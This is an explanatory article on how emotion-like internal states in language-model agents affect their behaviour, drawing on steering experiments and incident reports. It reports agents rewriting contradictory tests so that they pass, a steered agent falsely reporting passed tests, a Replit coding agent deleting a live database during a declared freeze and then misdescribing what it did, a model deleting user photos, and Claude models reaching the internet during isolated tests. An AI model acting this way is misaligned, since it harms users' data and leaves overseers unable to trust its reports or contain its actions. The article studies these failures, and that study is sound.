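Experiments on three larger models suggest that distress usually encourages cheating, as it seemed to in Claude. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B as agents working on multi-turn coding tasks. They had the models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, in which the task went either well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the researchers told the models not to use emotional words or state how the task was going. The difference between the two kinds of story gave a vector for "task badness".

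To check the vector, the researchers gave the models a sentence stating how many times a repair had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

In the main experiment, the agents had to make a program pass tests that contradicted each other. The right response was to report that this was impossible. Agents often changed the tests instead, despite instructions not to. In Qwen, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of a typical activation over the ten turns before the agent cheated. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over a comparable period.

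After the agent cheated, the reading fell to 0.8%, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs where the agent kept failing without cheating. The drop looks like relief, but cheating had also removed the obstacle, so the vector may only have reflected that the task was no longer going badly.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then subtracted vectors from Qwen's activations on a task where it almost always cheated. They also split task badness into a "mood" part, made up of directions for 53 emotions, and a remainder that mostly described the state of the task. They scaled both parts to the same length before steering with them.

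| Vector subtracted | Runs in which Qwen cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

The mood part had more effect than the task part, and its closest matches were desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. This is better evidence for an emotional influence than the small-model experiments, because a random vector had no effect and several related vectors had less. But the effect was not entirely specific, since subtracting nostalgia also reduced cheating by 14 points. On a second task, adding task badness raised Qwen's cheating rate from 41% to 87%, and adding desperation raised it to 83%.

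The steered agent still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but steering changed how long it kept trying honest repairs. With task badness added, it turned to the shortcut sooner, which is a form of impulsivity. With task badness reduced, in the runs where it did not cheat, it kept trying until it had no submissions left. This persistence was harmless here but would have lost money in the slot-machine games.

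Stronger suppression ended the cheating altogether, but at twice the dose the agent could no longer recognise failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. This agent would look ideal to a developer who measured only cheating, so a developer who wanted a calmer agent would also have to check that it still recognised failure.

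The other two models fit the pattern less well. In Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness raised cheating from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it at the strongest dose lowered cheating to 20%. In GPT-OSS-20B, tested on a different set of problems, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise cheating. Task badness readings in this model were also as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs with cheating.

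Gemma-2-2B differed from Claude, but its model family alone doesn't explain why, because Gemma-4-31B belongs to the same family. Unclear permission might explain the difference. In another task, Gemma-4-31B could copy a competitor's work, and the instructions didn't make clear whether this was allowed. Neither task badness nor desperation changed how often it copied. Distress may matter mainly when an agent recognises that a shortcut is forbidden.

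Even in Qwen, the natural rise in this state before cheating was only about a tenth of the steering dose. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in the state probably explain only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

### Mild and extreme emotion in a planning agent

Emotion steering can also affect how an agent does ordinary tasks that give it no reason to cheat. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent with three modules. A planner broke a task into steps, an executor carried them out with tools or further analysis, and a decider chose whether to revise the plan and which answer to submit. They tested the agent on a set of science questions, on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on GAIA, which tests general assistants.

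Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), then raised or lowered each on a scale from −10 to 10. Dominance is useful because, unlike valence and arousal, it can separate fear from anger.

In all three dimensions, success rose and then fell as the setting increased. The last column gives the difference between the best and worst settings as a share of the average.

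| Dimension | Best setting for overall success | Gain over neutral | Difference between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 (slightly unpleasant) | 16.0% | 145.2% |
| Arousal | +3 (slightly excited) | 16.7% | 57.6% |
| Dominance | +3 (slightly in control) | 28.0% | 145.5% |

The gains appear to be relative, because elsewhere the study describes a rise in accuracy from 57.5% to 60.7% as a 5.6% improvement. On that basis, a 28% gain would take an agent from completing 25 tasks in 100 to completing 32. The losses can be much larger. If success averaged 20% across the valence settings, the best and worst settings would be 29 percentage points apart.

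The best settings were slight unpleasantness, excitement and control, each found by testing one dimension separately. Together they resemble mild anger more than fear, but the results don't show that an agent steered towards mild anger would do best.

The decider comes closest to making a risk judgment, because it has to decide how much doubt justifies abandoning a plan. Lower valence and lower dominance made it revise plans more often. Positive dominance reduced revisions by 37.6% compared with negative dominance. An agent with little sense of control therefore acted more cautiously, but its first plans were also less likely to be workable, so more of them needed revision.

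Emotion affected the executor least, which makes sense because running a tool leaves less room for judgment. The modules also had different best settings, so a setting that helps one module can hurt the whole agent. For example, workable plans were most common at slightly low arousal (−3), while overall success peaked at slightly high arousal (+3).

Sun and colleagues connect the rise and fall to the classic idea in psychology that people perform best at moderate arousal. A simpler explanation is that a strong push in any direction damages a model's output. The small gains near neutral could partly come from choosing the best of several settings on the same tasks.

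A control experiment provides some evidence against this simpler explanation. When the researchers steered random features on a logic test, accuracy varied by only 3.4% across the valence settings, compared with 34.1% for the emotion features. They didn't run this control on the agent, where errors can build up over many steps. The agent results therefore show that steering can greatly change performance, but not how much of that change comes from emotion.

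### An agent that said it panicked

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

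That account is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. If it were true, a fear-like state would have led to a bad decision outside the laboratory, with the agent risking an entire database to deal with what may have been a minor fault.

After the deletion, Lemkin pushed the agent for an explanation and it used the word "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware. The software developer Goedecke adds in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated the agent and asked it to write an apology letter. People who apologise for a disaster often say they panicked, so a language model trained on human writing can give the same explanation whatever caused its error.

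As an invented example, suppose an agent questioned in this way would mention panic 60% of the time if a fear-like state had caused the deletion and 50% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that such a state caused the deletion should raise that estimate only to about 12% after reading the agent's statement.

The agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, a claim that was much easier to check. He did restore it, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. An agent that misdescribes the tool it runs on may also misdescribe its own internal states.

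Experiments on self-reports give further reason for doubt. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pain vector to three open models while they answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. None of the answers from the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named the pain in 2,880 steered trials. Even when the vector stayed active during the question, at most 1.9% of answers named pain at the usual dose.

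A simple classifier could still tell pain from sadness in the models' activations with at least 98% accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness vector. Such a state could therefore lead an agent to destroy a user's files without reporting anything unusual.

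Some self-reports do track internal states. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering along emotional directions changes models' numerical ratings of their state as expected, but also that asking for the rating disturbs the state. Ferrara also cites work in which other models sometimes detected concepts that researchers had injected. An agent may therefore be able to report panic accurately, but its report alone isn't enough to show that it was in that state.

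### What logs and internal readings would add

A full log of what the agent read, wrote and did before the deletion would be more useful than the agent's later explanation, and would help separate several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for before the deletion |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of the freeze | The instruction is missing from its working context, or its reasoning never mentions it |
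| It mistook the database for an empty one | Its reasoning treats the empty results as proof that there was nothing to lose |
| It ignored the freeze | Its reasoning mentions both the freeze and the live data, then proceeds |
| A fear-like state changed the decision | Its reasoning becomes shorter or less careful after the empty results, and a fear reading rises |

The first two patterns are failures of memory and belief, which need no emotional explanation. Even the last pattern would only be suggestive. In experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, 73% of Qwen's honest runs at some point reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. The rise in task badness within a run was more informative, but given a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, it would identify the cheating run only 77% of the time.

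Investigators would learn more by restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion. They could replace the empty results with normal ones, restate the freeze, or suppress the fear vector, and count how often the agent still deleted the database. If suppressing the fear vector prevented most deletions and suppressing random vectors did not, the claim that the agent panicked would have real support. They would also need to check that the agent still understood the empty results, since too much suppression can make an agent overlook failure.

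The internal part of this test requires access to the model's activations, and outsiders often don't even have the full log. Developers can give them more access. For example, after Claude models reached the open internet during security tests that were meant to be isolated, Anthropic agreed to give the outside evaluator METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

A single incident, even a well-documented one, couldn't show how often fear-like states lead to bad decisions. News reports cover agents that deleted databases, but not the runs in which an agent saw the same empty results and stopped to ask. Without those runs, nobody can tell whether a fear-like state makes an agent more likely to delete data or more likely to stop.

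Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, whether its error comes from a fear-like state, a forgotten instruction or a misread query.
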